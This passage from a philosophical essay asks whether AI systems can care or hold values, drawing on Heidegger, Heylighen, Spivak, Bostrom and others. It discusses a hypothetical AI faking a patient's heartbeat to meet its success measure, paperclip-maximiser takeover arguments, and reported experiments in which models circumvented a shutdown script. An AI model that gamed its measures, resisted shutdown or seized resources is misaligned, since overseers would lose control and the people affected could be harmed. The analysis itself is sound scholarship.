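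Lemelin makes a different claim, that without care a machine does not understand text at all, however skilfully it handles it. The argument draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who also influenced Haugeland. Heidegger used "care" to mean the basic structure of a human life rather than tenderness. People find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, such as a family, a language and a century. They act with a view to what they might become, and they are busy with whatever is in front of them, mostly doing it the way others do. These features form a whole because people's own lives are at issue for them. Lemelin gives the example of a biologist studying cell division, who attends closely to the details because getting them right is tied to her standing among colleagues, her hopes and her sense of who she is. On this account, engineers could not build a machine that understands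 and then add care as a further ability, because understanding already requires care.

This protects Haugeland's claim, but if a machine can translate the story, explain the joke and comfort the woman afterwards, and still understands nothing, then no performance could show that it does understand. A sceptic may fairly suspect that Lemelin has changed what "understand" means. But the claim that machines do not care could be true even if they do understand. A machine could understand why the woman blushed without being capable of embarrassment itself. Haugeland also left open whether machines might change, writing that they "at present" lack any personality.

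Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had built language programs, took up this tradition with Fernando Flores in their 1986 book, *Understanding Computers and Cognition*. As the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2025) explains in *Care at the Edge of Automation*, they argued that a promise is more than information because it commits someone to bringing something about. When a taxi app reports that a driver is on the way, it is passing on a commitment the driver has made. If nobody comes, the passenger can accuse the driver, but not the app, of breaking a promise.

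Winograd's slides for a 2025 talk at the Topos Institute include a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly toy with a chatbot inside. Emma, who is four, tells all her toys she loves them, but Grem replied that it loved her too. She came to believe it would always be there for her, though nobody had made that commitment. Winograd's practical conclusion, given in an interview with The Almanac, a Californian newspaper, was that people should not use AI where human care is what really matters. This conclusion is easier to defend than Lemelin's claim about understanding, since it requires only that Grem does not love Emma now.

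Rousse has since described care in a way that fits poorly with the rest of the tradition. His position paper *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) treats care as a set of related skills instead of a feeling. The skills are noticing what matters, putting it into words, taking a stand on it and coordinating with others to look after it. He mainly worries that people will lose these skills if machines do too much for them. But machines can often acquire skills, and they already put things into words fluently. Rousse would need a further reason to deny that they could ever learn the rest, and he suggests one when he says that care is probably grounded in the fragility of mortal, social, biological beings.

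### The argument from life

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel develops that thought in much more detail. He starts from the difference between living and non-living things. A river that runs dry does nothing about it, and a ball goes wherever someone pushes it. By contrast, a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, and a plant will grow deeper roots to reach it.

Heylighen explains the difference by autopoiesis, or self-production. A living thing constantly makes its own parts, including its proteins, membranes and cells. To keep doing so, it has to take in food or sunlight and get rid of waste. If the process stops, the organism dies. Some conditions therefore help it continue while others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks the distinction between good and bad comes from this.

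Evolution has given organisms internal stand-ins for natural selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. A bacterium that senses less and less food changes direction. Evolution later added selectors that act further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, but an animal that can imagine the pain will avoid the bush. Humans have so many of these mechanisms that they can compare imagined futures and set their own goals. Heylighen stresses that the selectors work locally, often conflict, and never add up to a single score.

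Computers do not make their own parts. Staff and equipment manage a data centre's electricity and cooling, and Heylighen says that the flow of energy plays no role in the AI's decisions. If the power failed, the AI would stop. It exists to produce answers for people, and any goals it forms serve a goal that a user gave it. Heylighen counts reinforcement learning as a kind of vicarious selection, but it selects responses for their usefulness to people, whereas evolution selected organisms for their own survival. He concludes that language models have "acquired preferences" without "inherent values". They can imitate human value judgments very accurately, but no prompt can be good or bad for them.

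He also argues that when a chatbot writes that a remark has made it anxious, its weights stay the same, and the only trace is in the record of the conversation, which the user can delete. A person who is upset changes throughout the body, from hormones to digestion, and acts differently afterwards. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that nothing matters to the chatbot at the time, since someone with severe amnesia may mind an insult and still forget it within minutes.

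The argument from life explains well how values first arose, but it is less convincing as an account of what every valuer must have now. People value many things that do nothing to keep them alive, and some go on hunger strike for a cause. Heylighen can reply that they are using an apparatus that evolved for survival. That is surely how the apparatus arose, but if it can now serve aims that threaten the body, something built in another way might conceivably serve such aims too. Heylighen would have to show that a valuer needs a self-maintaining body at the moment of valuing, and his evolutionary account does not show this by itself.

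### A robot with needs of its own

When its battery runs low, a floor-cleaning robot stops cleaning and looks for its charger, much as the thirsty animal looks for water. Hardly anyone thinks the charger matters to the robot, so people who accept the argument from life need to explain why the animal's search is different.

Heylighen does not think that a robot body is enough to make an AI value anything. Sensors and limbs could help it connect words with things. But a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity, and it has nothing like an animal's network of hormones, nerves and tissues, which responds to even slight changes in the conditions for staying alive. A flat battery is an inconvenience for the robot's owner, who can recharge it later, whereas an animal that runs out of water dies.

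Heylighen says he does not want to restrict experience to biological organisms. By his reasoning, a robot would have the beginnings of inherent values if it had to find its own energy and make its own replacement parts or else break down irreparably. He thinks nobody is ready to build such a system, though researchers may be able to simulate simple self-producing networks. His argument against machines having values is therefore much stronger for today's language models than for machines in general.

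It is also doubtful whether self-maintenance is enough. A bacterium meets this condition, since it moves towards sugar and will die without food. But valuing, in the full sense, involves endorsing what one pursues, which a bacterium does not do. So the argument from life may identify something that valuers need while leaving out most of what distinguishes a person's loyalty to a friend from a bacterium's pursuit of sugar.

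A machine with values of its own might be unwelcome. Heylighen points out that natural selection favours selfishness, so a machine that fought for its own survival could well put people second. *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* quotes a similar worry from Rousse's friend Blake Elias that a machine that could really care might not care about the same things as people, or about people at all. Heylighen finds AI's lack of inherent values reassuring because he thinks it removes any motive to dominate humanity. He also argues separately against the idea that intelligence and values can vary independently.

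### Spivak's heartbeat example

In the early twentieth century, "computers" were people, often women, who did long calculations by hand. In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) writes that Alan Turing extracted the mechanism of their work: they read a symbol, replaced it, moved along the page and kept track of where they were. Turing left out why they did it. One woman might have cared about the project, and another about feeding her family. Turing did not need these reasons for his purposes, but Spivak thinks it is a mistake to treat the mechanism as a model of the whole person.

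He provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a happy life for a child, and staying faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". A person who cares wants to find out how the thing is really doing. If they find that a measurement no longer tracks this, or that the goal was wrong, they change it.

Suppose a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and defines success as detecting a heartbeat. The computer can succeed by keeping the patient's heart beating or by playing the sound of a heartbeat next to the detector. Both count equally under its instructions, and the second is far easier. Unless another condition rules it out, the computer may install a sound generator and continue to meet the definition of success while the patient dies.

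The staff could also require, for instance, that the patient have normal blood pressure. But a blood pressure reading is another measurement, and the computer could get a normal one by putting the cuff on somebody healthy. The staff could forbid that too, but each new rule blocks only a trick that somebody has thought of, and the computer still succeeds by meeting the rules. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise it.

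A nurse who found the sound generator would run to the patient. Her definition of success may have been no better than the computer's, since she may never have considered that anyone could fake a heartbeat. But she was listening to the sound to learn how the patient was, so once she knew it was fake, she would look for another way to find out. Spivak argues that "no particular objective exhausts" what a carer is answerable to.

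### Could a machine pass Spivak's test?

The computer in the example is crude. Because of its training, a current language model will answer, when asked, that a recording does not keep anybody alive. Engineers could also instruct an agent to treat every reading as fallible evidence about the patient, to investigate when readings conflict, and to question its own instructions if following them seemed to harm the patient. Such an agent might do what the nurse does in every case anyone thought to test. The fact that somebody gave the agent its instructions seems a poor reason to discount it, since somebody also taught the nurse.

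Spivak accepts most of this. He imagines an AI that takes responsibility for the servers it runs on, keeps checking their actual condition, and changes what it does when they deteriorate. He agrees that programmers could in principle build such an AI. But he does not think that tracking the servers' condition would be enough, however well the AI did it. He thinks the AI would also have to want the servers to be all right, so that their decay bothered it, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered.

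A warning light in a car shows why Spivak adds the last condition. A driver can get rid of the light by having the engine repaired or by covering it with tape. Spivak thinks that evolution has made the feelings that matter most hard to cover up. People who put off a serious problem for too long wake up at night in a cold sweat. Organisms that could easily silence such signals did not survive. He admits that he does not know how to specify signals that a machine could not easily silence, and suspects that this is the real difficulty.

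An observer could check one part of Spivak's test, but perhaps not the other. Engineers could try to build a signal that is harder to silence than to satisfy, and others could test whether they had succeeded. People would not fully pass this part either, since they sometimes avoid a signal, such as an unopened bill, instead of dealing with it. If being bothered only means having such a signal, then a machine could pass, and Spivak is close to those who think that care is a way of functioning. If the machine must also feel bad, its good conduct could not show that it cares. Spivak connects care closely with feeling but does not say clearly which he means. He bets that people will one day invent "careputers", so he denies only that present computers care.

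He bases that denial partly on his own experience. He finds that language models do poor work unless he keeps checking on them, and that when he abandons a project it stays on his mind, while the model returns to it only if he asks it to. The second observation is better evidence because it concerns where the interest in the project comes from. Poor work could have many causes, and a surgeon who cares a great deal about her patients may still make mistakes.

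### Arguments from what machines lack

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) say they think this way of arguing is suspect. They defend the view that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and goals. One mistake, they argue, is treating poor performance as evidence that a mind is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts and desires.

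Another mistake is the "just an X" fallacy, such as concluding that a language model is just a text predictor because it predicts text. More than one description can be true of the same thing. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and it is also worth a hundred dollars. Arguing that machines do not value anything only because they calculate would commit this fallacy. Weizenbaum sometimes comes close to doing so, but Heylighen avoids it by giving a reason why a system that merely calculates for others would have nothing at stake.

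Cappelen and Dever call more careful arguments "games of lack". These arguments claim that minds or desires require some feature and that ChatGPT lacks it. Cappelen and Dever discuss eight, including arguments that ChatGPT has no body, that it cannot feel pleasure or displeasure and so has no desires, and that nothing is better or worse for it. A defender of AI minds can deny that the feature is necessary or that ChatGPT lacks it. The defender can also argue in reverse that if ChatGPT plainly has goals, and goals require the feature, then ChatGPT must have it.

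This is useful because it requires Heylighen to show that values need a self-maintaining body, and Haugeland's followers to show that values need a sense of self, rather than just note that computers have neither. Heylighen's claim seems hard to show, given the example of the hunger striker. Philosophers also dispute whether moral agency requires consciousness, so critics cannot assume that it does.

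Running the argument backwards is riskier, because it depends on how obvious the starting point is. Cappelen and Dever begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, which many people would grant. But ELIZA's users also thought it obvious that the program understood them, and they were wrong. It is even less obvious that ChatGPT values honesty, so a critic can reasonably ask for more evidence than an impression.

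Even having goals would not show that an AI values anything, because wanting something is not enough to value it. If Cappelen and Dever are right, a language model can have aims and wants, which Weizenbaum and Heylighen would deny. But it might not endorse those aims, or notice and mind if they stopped doing anyone any good. An AI could have goals in Cappelen and Dever's sense and still give no weight to the people around it.

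## The view that an AI can have goals of its own and be indifferent to people

People who think a highly intelligent AI could be dangerous without disliking anyone usually give the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI much more capable than any person, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may understand human suffering fully and still give it no weight, because suffering makes no difference to the number of paperclips. People who use this example don't expect a company to build such a machine on purpose. The goal is deliberately silly, so that nobody assumes a clever machine must want what clever people want.

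### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) calls the idea behind the example the orthogonality thesis and defends it in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals were the axes of a graph, there could be an agent at nearly every point. Besides the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom imagines an AI that only counts the grains of sand on Boracay, and another that calculates the digits of pi for ever.

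Bostrom's thesis is easier to accept because he assumes little about what intelligence and goals are. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. A goal only has to guide what the agent does. The agent need not feel anything about it, and Bostrom allows for systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire.

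One argument for this view draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a donation would save a life will give only if they also want something the donation would achieve. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth about right and wrong and still have no motive to act on any of them.

Many philosophers reject Hume's theory that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, so Bostrom gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a desire strong enough to override any beliefs that do motivate by themselves. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or it might be too alien to have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Philosophers who think that high intelligence brings moral concern have to answer all three possibilities.

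The thesis is only about what is possible. It does not imply that a paperclip maximiser is likely, or that engineers could easily give a very intelligent AI any goal they liked. Bostrom thought that a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than human-like values. That was a natural assumption in 2012, but it looks weaker for language models. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them for a particular job, so it would probably take some effort to give one counting sand as its only goal.

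### From indifference to harm

An AI that gave no weight to people could still be harmless. The argument that it would be dangerous has five premises:

1. The AI has some final goal.
2. Human welfare has no weight in that goal.
3. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with almost any final goal.
4. People use resources that the AI could use, and they can interfere with it.
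5. The AI is powerful enough to get its way.

If all five are true, the AI has a reason to take things that people need and to stop people from interfering, it has no reason to hold back, and it will succeed.

Premise 1 is needed because an AI without a final goal would have no reason to do anything. Premise 2 is needed because an AI whose goal gave enough weight to human welfare would look for a way to get what it wanted without hurting people. The orthogonality thesis shows only that premise 2 could be true. Premise 3, that resources and survival are useful, explains why goals as different as making paperclips and computing digits of pi would lead to the same conflict. Premise 4 explains why the conflict would be with people. Premise 5, that the AI is powerful, explains why the conflict would be a catastrophe, since people could switch off a weaker machine.

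Premise 3 is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Steve Omohundro proposed the idea in 2008. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains that he reasoned from microeconomics and made no assumptions about machine psychology. Bostrom later listed things that agents with many different goals would have reason to pursue. The paperclip maximiser would try to keep running, because the longer it runs, the more paperclips it can make. It would resist having its goal changed, because a version of itself that wanted staples would make fewer paperclips. It would also have reason to become more intelligent, develop better technology, and acquire more metal and energy.

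Even an AI with a modest goal might keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI has no reason to stop if checking doesn't require giving up anything it cares about.

The AI might also behave well for years. If people run the mines and factories, keeping them healthy and content may be the best way to make paperclips. But their welfare would matter to the AI only as a means, as the workers' health did to the warehouse agent. Bostrom warns that once such an AI expected to do better by destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

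### Why it would not need to hate anyone

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". Yudkowsky adds that people are made of atoms that the AI can use for something else.

People's atoms are probably the least important reason an indifferent AI would be dangerous. Plants and animals store energy that a machine could burn, and a machine that took most of the sun's output would leave the Earth to freeze, even if it never touched a human being. People could also be a threat to the AI. If they had built one extremely powerful AI, they could build another with different goals, and the first might find it easier to get rid of people than to defend itself against whatever they built next.

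People have treated other species in much the same way. *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025) recounts a comparison with orangutans from the book, which Yudkowsky published that year with his colleague Nate Soares. Most people wish orangutans well, but people have destroyed much of their forest because they wanted the land.

### Goals that nobody chose

Premise 2, that human welfare has no weight in the AI's goal, needs a defence because AI companies are trying to build systems that help people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training could produce such an AI even though nobody wanted it. Engineers train a modern AI rather than design it part by part, and they know very little about how its billions of weights make it behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA.

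Evolution is their main example of how a process like this can go wrong. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they looked for food rich in energy. Evolution gave them a taste for sugar, which usually led them to the right food, rather than a desire for energy itself. When people gained more control over what they ate, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the book's online supplement, makes a similar point about squirrels, which store nuts because they want to store nuts, not as part of a plan to pass on their genes.

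In the same way, developers might train an AI to give answers that people approve of, but produce one that wants signs of approval, or something stranger that coincided with approval during training. The difference might not show while the AI had little power. With more power, the AI might drug people so that they expressed happiness, or pursue something as unrelated to human flourishing as sucralose is to nutrition.

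Arora and colleagues found side effects when they trained models for a single value. This gives some support to the first part of this argument, that developers do not get exactly what they train for. But the side effects were mostly related values and flattery, not bizarre new aims.

Some critics think training is more like breeding dogs than like evolution. Breeders choose animals with the temperament they want, look at the puppies, and correct their mistakes in the next generation, and most dogs are friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that no breeder has produced a dog more intelligent than its owner, and that a breeder can watch a dog in nearly all the situations it will ever face. This reply has some force, because good behaviour in training is weaker evidence about what an AI would do with powers it had never had before. Still, an AI whose goals differed a good deal from what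 its makers intended could still give human welfare some weight. The sucralose example makes it believable that an AI's goals would differ in this way, but it does much less to show that the AI would be likely to give human welfare no weight.

### Can a machine without drives have a motive?

In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, Cashmore (2026) says that people imagine AI rising against them because they credit it with human emotions and drives, which machines do not have. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that the word "goal" misleads people. He argues that an animal's goals are drives that persist in every situation and come with a deep impulse to preserve itself, while a program's goals are narrow targets that apply only in a particular context and involve no desire to survive.

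The usual reply is that an agent can have a reason to do something without any urge to do it. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's phrase "basic drives" because it suggested an inner urge. He pointed out that most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things, but nobody would say they have a "drive" to do it. Likewise, a chess program protects its queen without being fond of it. If the paperclip maximiser kept itself running, it would do so to make more paperclips, and it need not fear being switched off. Cashmore himself accepts that an unfeeling AI that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself, as living things do without consciously wanting to survive.

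TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* also argues that competition will favour AIs that act selfishly, and that "selfishness doesn't require malice or even sentience". In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and that this argument is not compelling as it stands. Instrumental convergence is a separate argument for the same danger and does not depend on the Darwinian one. It would apply even to the first machine of its kind, which had never competed with anything, as long as the machine could plan.

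On this view, "values" are whatever steers a system, whether or not it feels anything. Soares illustrates this with a parable in the book's supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* An AI burns every human being for fuel, takes apart the stars, and fills galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy some abstract drives it picked up in training. It never had feelings and takes no pleasure in the shows. Heylighen found AI's lack of inherent values reassuring, but for Soares the AI's lack of feeling makes the outcome bleaker and no less likely. Both can agree that nothing matters to the machine, but they disagree about whether something has to matter to it before it can be dangerous.

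Experiments on shutting down language models bear on this view, though less directly than people sometimes suggest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to accept being shut down reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system.

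If the models had been afraid of dying, that last explanation ought to have made things worse. It seems more likely that they were trying to finish the maths problems or were confused about which instruction took priority. So a system may obstruct a shutdown without any instinct for survival, as Bostrom would expect, but in these experiments a clear enough instruction usually prevented this. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions that a model's answers in such tests can look like self-preservation without showing that the model has that goal or would behave the same way elsewhere.

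The objection is more serious when it concerns the kind of goals AIs have. If a program's goal is narrow and ends with the task, it has little reason to gather resources for the distant future. Heylighen also criticises the assumption that an intelligent agent has one overriding goal. In his view, agents have many values that they must trade off against each other, and an agent that pursued only paperclips would never get beyond a small niche.

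Having many goals is not enough to make an AI safe, however. The puppet shows in Soares's parable are complex, and no two puppets say the same thing, but none of that complexity involves concern for people. A company that wants profit, market share and a good reputation has several goals, and it can still poison a river if doing so doesn't interfere with any of them. An AI would be safer if one of its goals were about people's welfare and that goal carried enough weight.

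### Would it leave people alone?

An AI that did not care about people could mine the asteroids and use the Earth as well, which is one answer to the suggestion that it might go elsewhere because space is vast. The sun holds far more energy than all the Earth's forests, but an indifferent AI would still use the forests if it could get more energy out of them than it used to collect it. People who pass up a small gain, such as a coin in the street, usually do so because collecting it is a nuisance, but hardly anything would be a nuisance for a powerful enough machine.

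An AI that is indifferent to people might also find them worth keeping. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* cites species that benefit from one another, such as humans and bees, and suggests that an AI might protect people in case they became useful later. But it also says that some versions of this would resemble domestication. Horses are a discouraging precedent, because their numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car, and many of those that remain are alive because some people like horses.

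These answers assume an AI that can do almost anything with very little effort. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways of acquiring resources may not find them worth pursuing, and that powerful rivals could change its calculations. A less powerful AI would have much more to lose from fighting humanity and much more to gain from trade. So the argument is considerably weaker for an AI that is only as capable as a large company, although such an AI could still do a great deal of harm.

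The AI might also care about people just a little. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so an AI that could reach all of them would give up only about one hundred-billionth of them by leaving the sun alone. Even a very slight concern for people might outweigh that loss.

Yudkowsky and Soares's side has two replies. The first is that making an AI care a little, and keep caring as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is nearly as hard as making it care fully. This seems doubtful, because developers who aim at concern for people and miss seem more likely to produce a weak or distorted concern than none. The second, better reply is that an AI with a distorted concern might prefer something that resembled people, like the human-shaped puppets in the parable, to the people themselves.

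Orangutans are also a better example of slight concern than of indifference, since most people would prefer them to thrive. That concern has not saved most of their forest, but orangutans still exist, and some people work hard to protect them.

### Does rationality lead to these goals?

Several philosophers have argued that instrumental convergence is much weaker than Bostrom supposed. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to take over the world first.

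He then tests the thesis mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. Each complete way that the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. If P_A(W) is how probable Sia thinks W is when it does A, the expected utility of A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

where Σ means adding up over every W. Sia does whatever has the highest expected utility. Gallow picks the values of D at random, in such a way that no outcome is favoured in advance, high and low values are equally likely, and the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. It follows that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. This holds even if one act is wiping out humanity and the other is gardening.

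When Sia has more than two options, some biases appear, including one towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it would choose a. There are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. Sia will change its desires only if it likes the last result best. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

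Gallow also finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and acts that lead to more choices later. Neither is a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. A Sia with random desires will probably play, because playing opens up more possible plans. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", and that the parts of it that are true do not make catastrophe the default outcome.

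Critics objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, which single decisions cannot show. Gallow answered that his results extend to sequences of decisions. A bigger difficulty is that random desires are very unlike the goals developers train for. With random desires, Sia might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. People actually give machines goals such as curing diseases, winning wars or making money, which more resources nearly always help to achieve. So Gallow has shown that rationality alone does not lead an AI to seek resources, but the goals people choose still might. However, if defenders of the argument appeal to the goals developers train for, they can no longer treat an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, and developers also train for concern for people.

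The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raises a related problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. The claim that resources promote almost any goal requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and he argues that the existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the thesis.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the item on Bostrom's list that did best in Gallow's test, the preservation of one's goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. Southan,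 Ward and Semler say she was never irrational. A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew her decision would prevent it.

The critic seems to be right about any planner that judges the future by its current goals, and an AI that pursues long-term projects would probably be built to plan that way. But Southan's claim is narrower than it sounds, because he accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful, grants that AIs may keep theirs for other reasons, and does not predict that they will abandon them. A changeable goal would not necessarily be safer either, since a paperclip maximiser that switched to staples would need just as much metal.

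Thorstad's criticism would apply even if everything on Bostrom's list were useful for almost every goal. An AI may have many final goals, and staying in operation could help with one while damaging another, such as respect for people's wellbeing. A catastrophe for humanity would also ruin many goals that an AI might have. Thorstad argues that anyone who concludes that an AI would resist being switched off when it was about to cause such a catastrophe has to assume that it places no final value on human welfare, or that its other goals would outweigh the disaster. That assumption is close to premise 2, and it is a claim about what training puts into a particular system, so the usefulness of metal and energy is not evidence for it.

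## The view that high intelligence brings moral concern with it

Some philosophers and scientists think that an AI clever enough to threaten humanity would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. The idea goes back at least to Socrates, who held that nobody does wrong knowingly, so anyone who behaves badly has failed to understand something.

Claims that apply this idea to AI vary widely in strength. The strongest is that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, must be moral, whoever builds it and for whatever purpose. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A more cautious claim is that a superintelligence will be moral by default, because an agent normally learns to take others into account in the course of becoming intelligent. This is compatible with the orthogonality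 thesis, which is only about what is possible, but it would make the thesis much less alarming. Others claim only that language models absorb human morality from the same text that gives them their knowledge.

### From moral truth to moral motivation

The usual argument that a superintelligence must be moral comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral judgments are and whether they can be true. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, credits it to the mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises:

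1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. This is moral realism.
2. It is possible to find out which claims these are, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and would be motivated to do it.

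The argument's two premises, moral realism and internalism, each have respectable support. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and not care. But the argument needs both premises, and realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. A realist who thinks moral judgments are beliefs about facts, and who agrees with Hume that beliefs alone cannot motivate, has to be an externalist.

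Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise, that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or who are thinking rationally about what to do. A severely depressed man may judge that he ought to ring his sister but feel no inclination to do it. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal either. Even if its moral judgments always gave it some motivation, its desire for paperclips could be stronger.

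Dung grants the strong version for the sake of argument but thinks the conclusion still does not follow. Internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about how moral knowledge will affect those who acquire it. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write excellent papers and give good advice without feeling any inclination to behave well. They only deny that such a professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would conclude that it had not meant what it said, which Dung calls "not comforting."

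A defender could answer that this machine would lack some moral knowledge and that a superintelligence would lack none. But if moral knowledge requires motivation, nobody can assume that skill at predicting and planning will bring moral knowledge with it. The second premise would then assume what the argument is supposed to prove.

Another argument for the same conclusion appeals to consistency. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that any agent contradicts itself if it does not respect the basic rights of other agents. Roughly, an agent that claims a right to the freedom it needs to act must grant the same right to every other agent. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention a proposal that AI systems would converge on a morality of this kind. The weak point is the step from wanting freedom to claiming a right to it. A paperclip maximiser would want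 freedom and try to get it, but it need not think that anybody owed it any.

Even a perfectly moral superintelligence might not be good for people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise the possibility that the most ethical course would be to end the human species. This seems very unlikely, but someone who believes that moral truths don't depend on what people think can't rule it out just because people would hate it.

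### Psychopaths as a test of internalism

Psychologists might be able to find out whether anyone can make a moral judgment and be unmoved by it, and psychopaths are the obvious people to study. Jack Henry Abbott, a criminal diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that there were emotions he knew "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This could almost describe a language model, and Nerantzi (2025) uses the passage to open a comparison of psychopaths and AI agents in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*.

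Psychopaths usually know what society forbids. They aren't deluded, and many can read other people well enough to manipulate them, but they share little of what others feel. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair and his colleagues tested whether psychopaths could tell moral rules from conventions. Most people think hitting someone is wrong in a different way from talking in class, because hitting hurts somebody. The psychopaths did not draw this distinction. When the researchers asked why it was wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some replied, "It's not socially acceptable."

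Internalists can use this result. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that psychopaths do not fully grasp moral concepts, so their lack of motivation does not show that someone can make a real moral judgment and be unmoved by it. But the evidence now looks less secure. Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues later gave prisoners a similar task, but told them in advance how many of the acts were moral wrongs. Prisoners with high overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. Perhaps psychopaths can draw the distinction when they have a reason to try.

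The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that people with a certain kind of brain damage are a better test. One well-known patient, Elliot, was a businessman until a tumour and the surgery for it damaged his frontal lobe. He became emotionally numb, took foolish risks and struggled even to choose a time for a doctor's appointment. Patients like him learned moral language normally before their injuries and can still reason well about moral questions. Roskies argues that they make genuine moral judgments without the usual motivation, which would refute internalism. Kennett and Fine reply that researchers mostly asked these patients about hypothetical cases. Internalism is about people's judgments of what they themselves ought to do now, and the patients' everyday decisions are so disordered that they may not be making such judgments at all.

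On either account, a superintelligent AI could lack moral concern. If Roskies is right, strong internalism is false, and an AI could know what was wrong without caring. If Kennett and Fine are right, internalism can still be true, but only because some intelligent people can talk competently about morality without making moral judgments, and an AI could do the same.

#### Psychopaths, AI agents and responsibility

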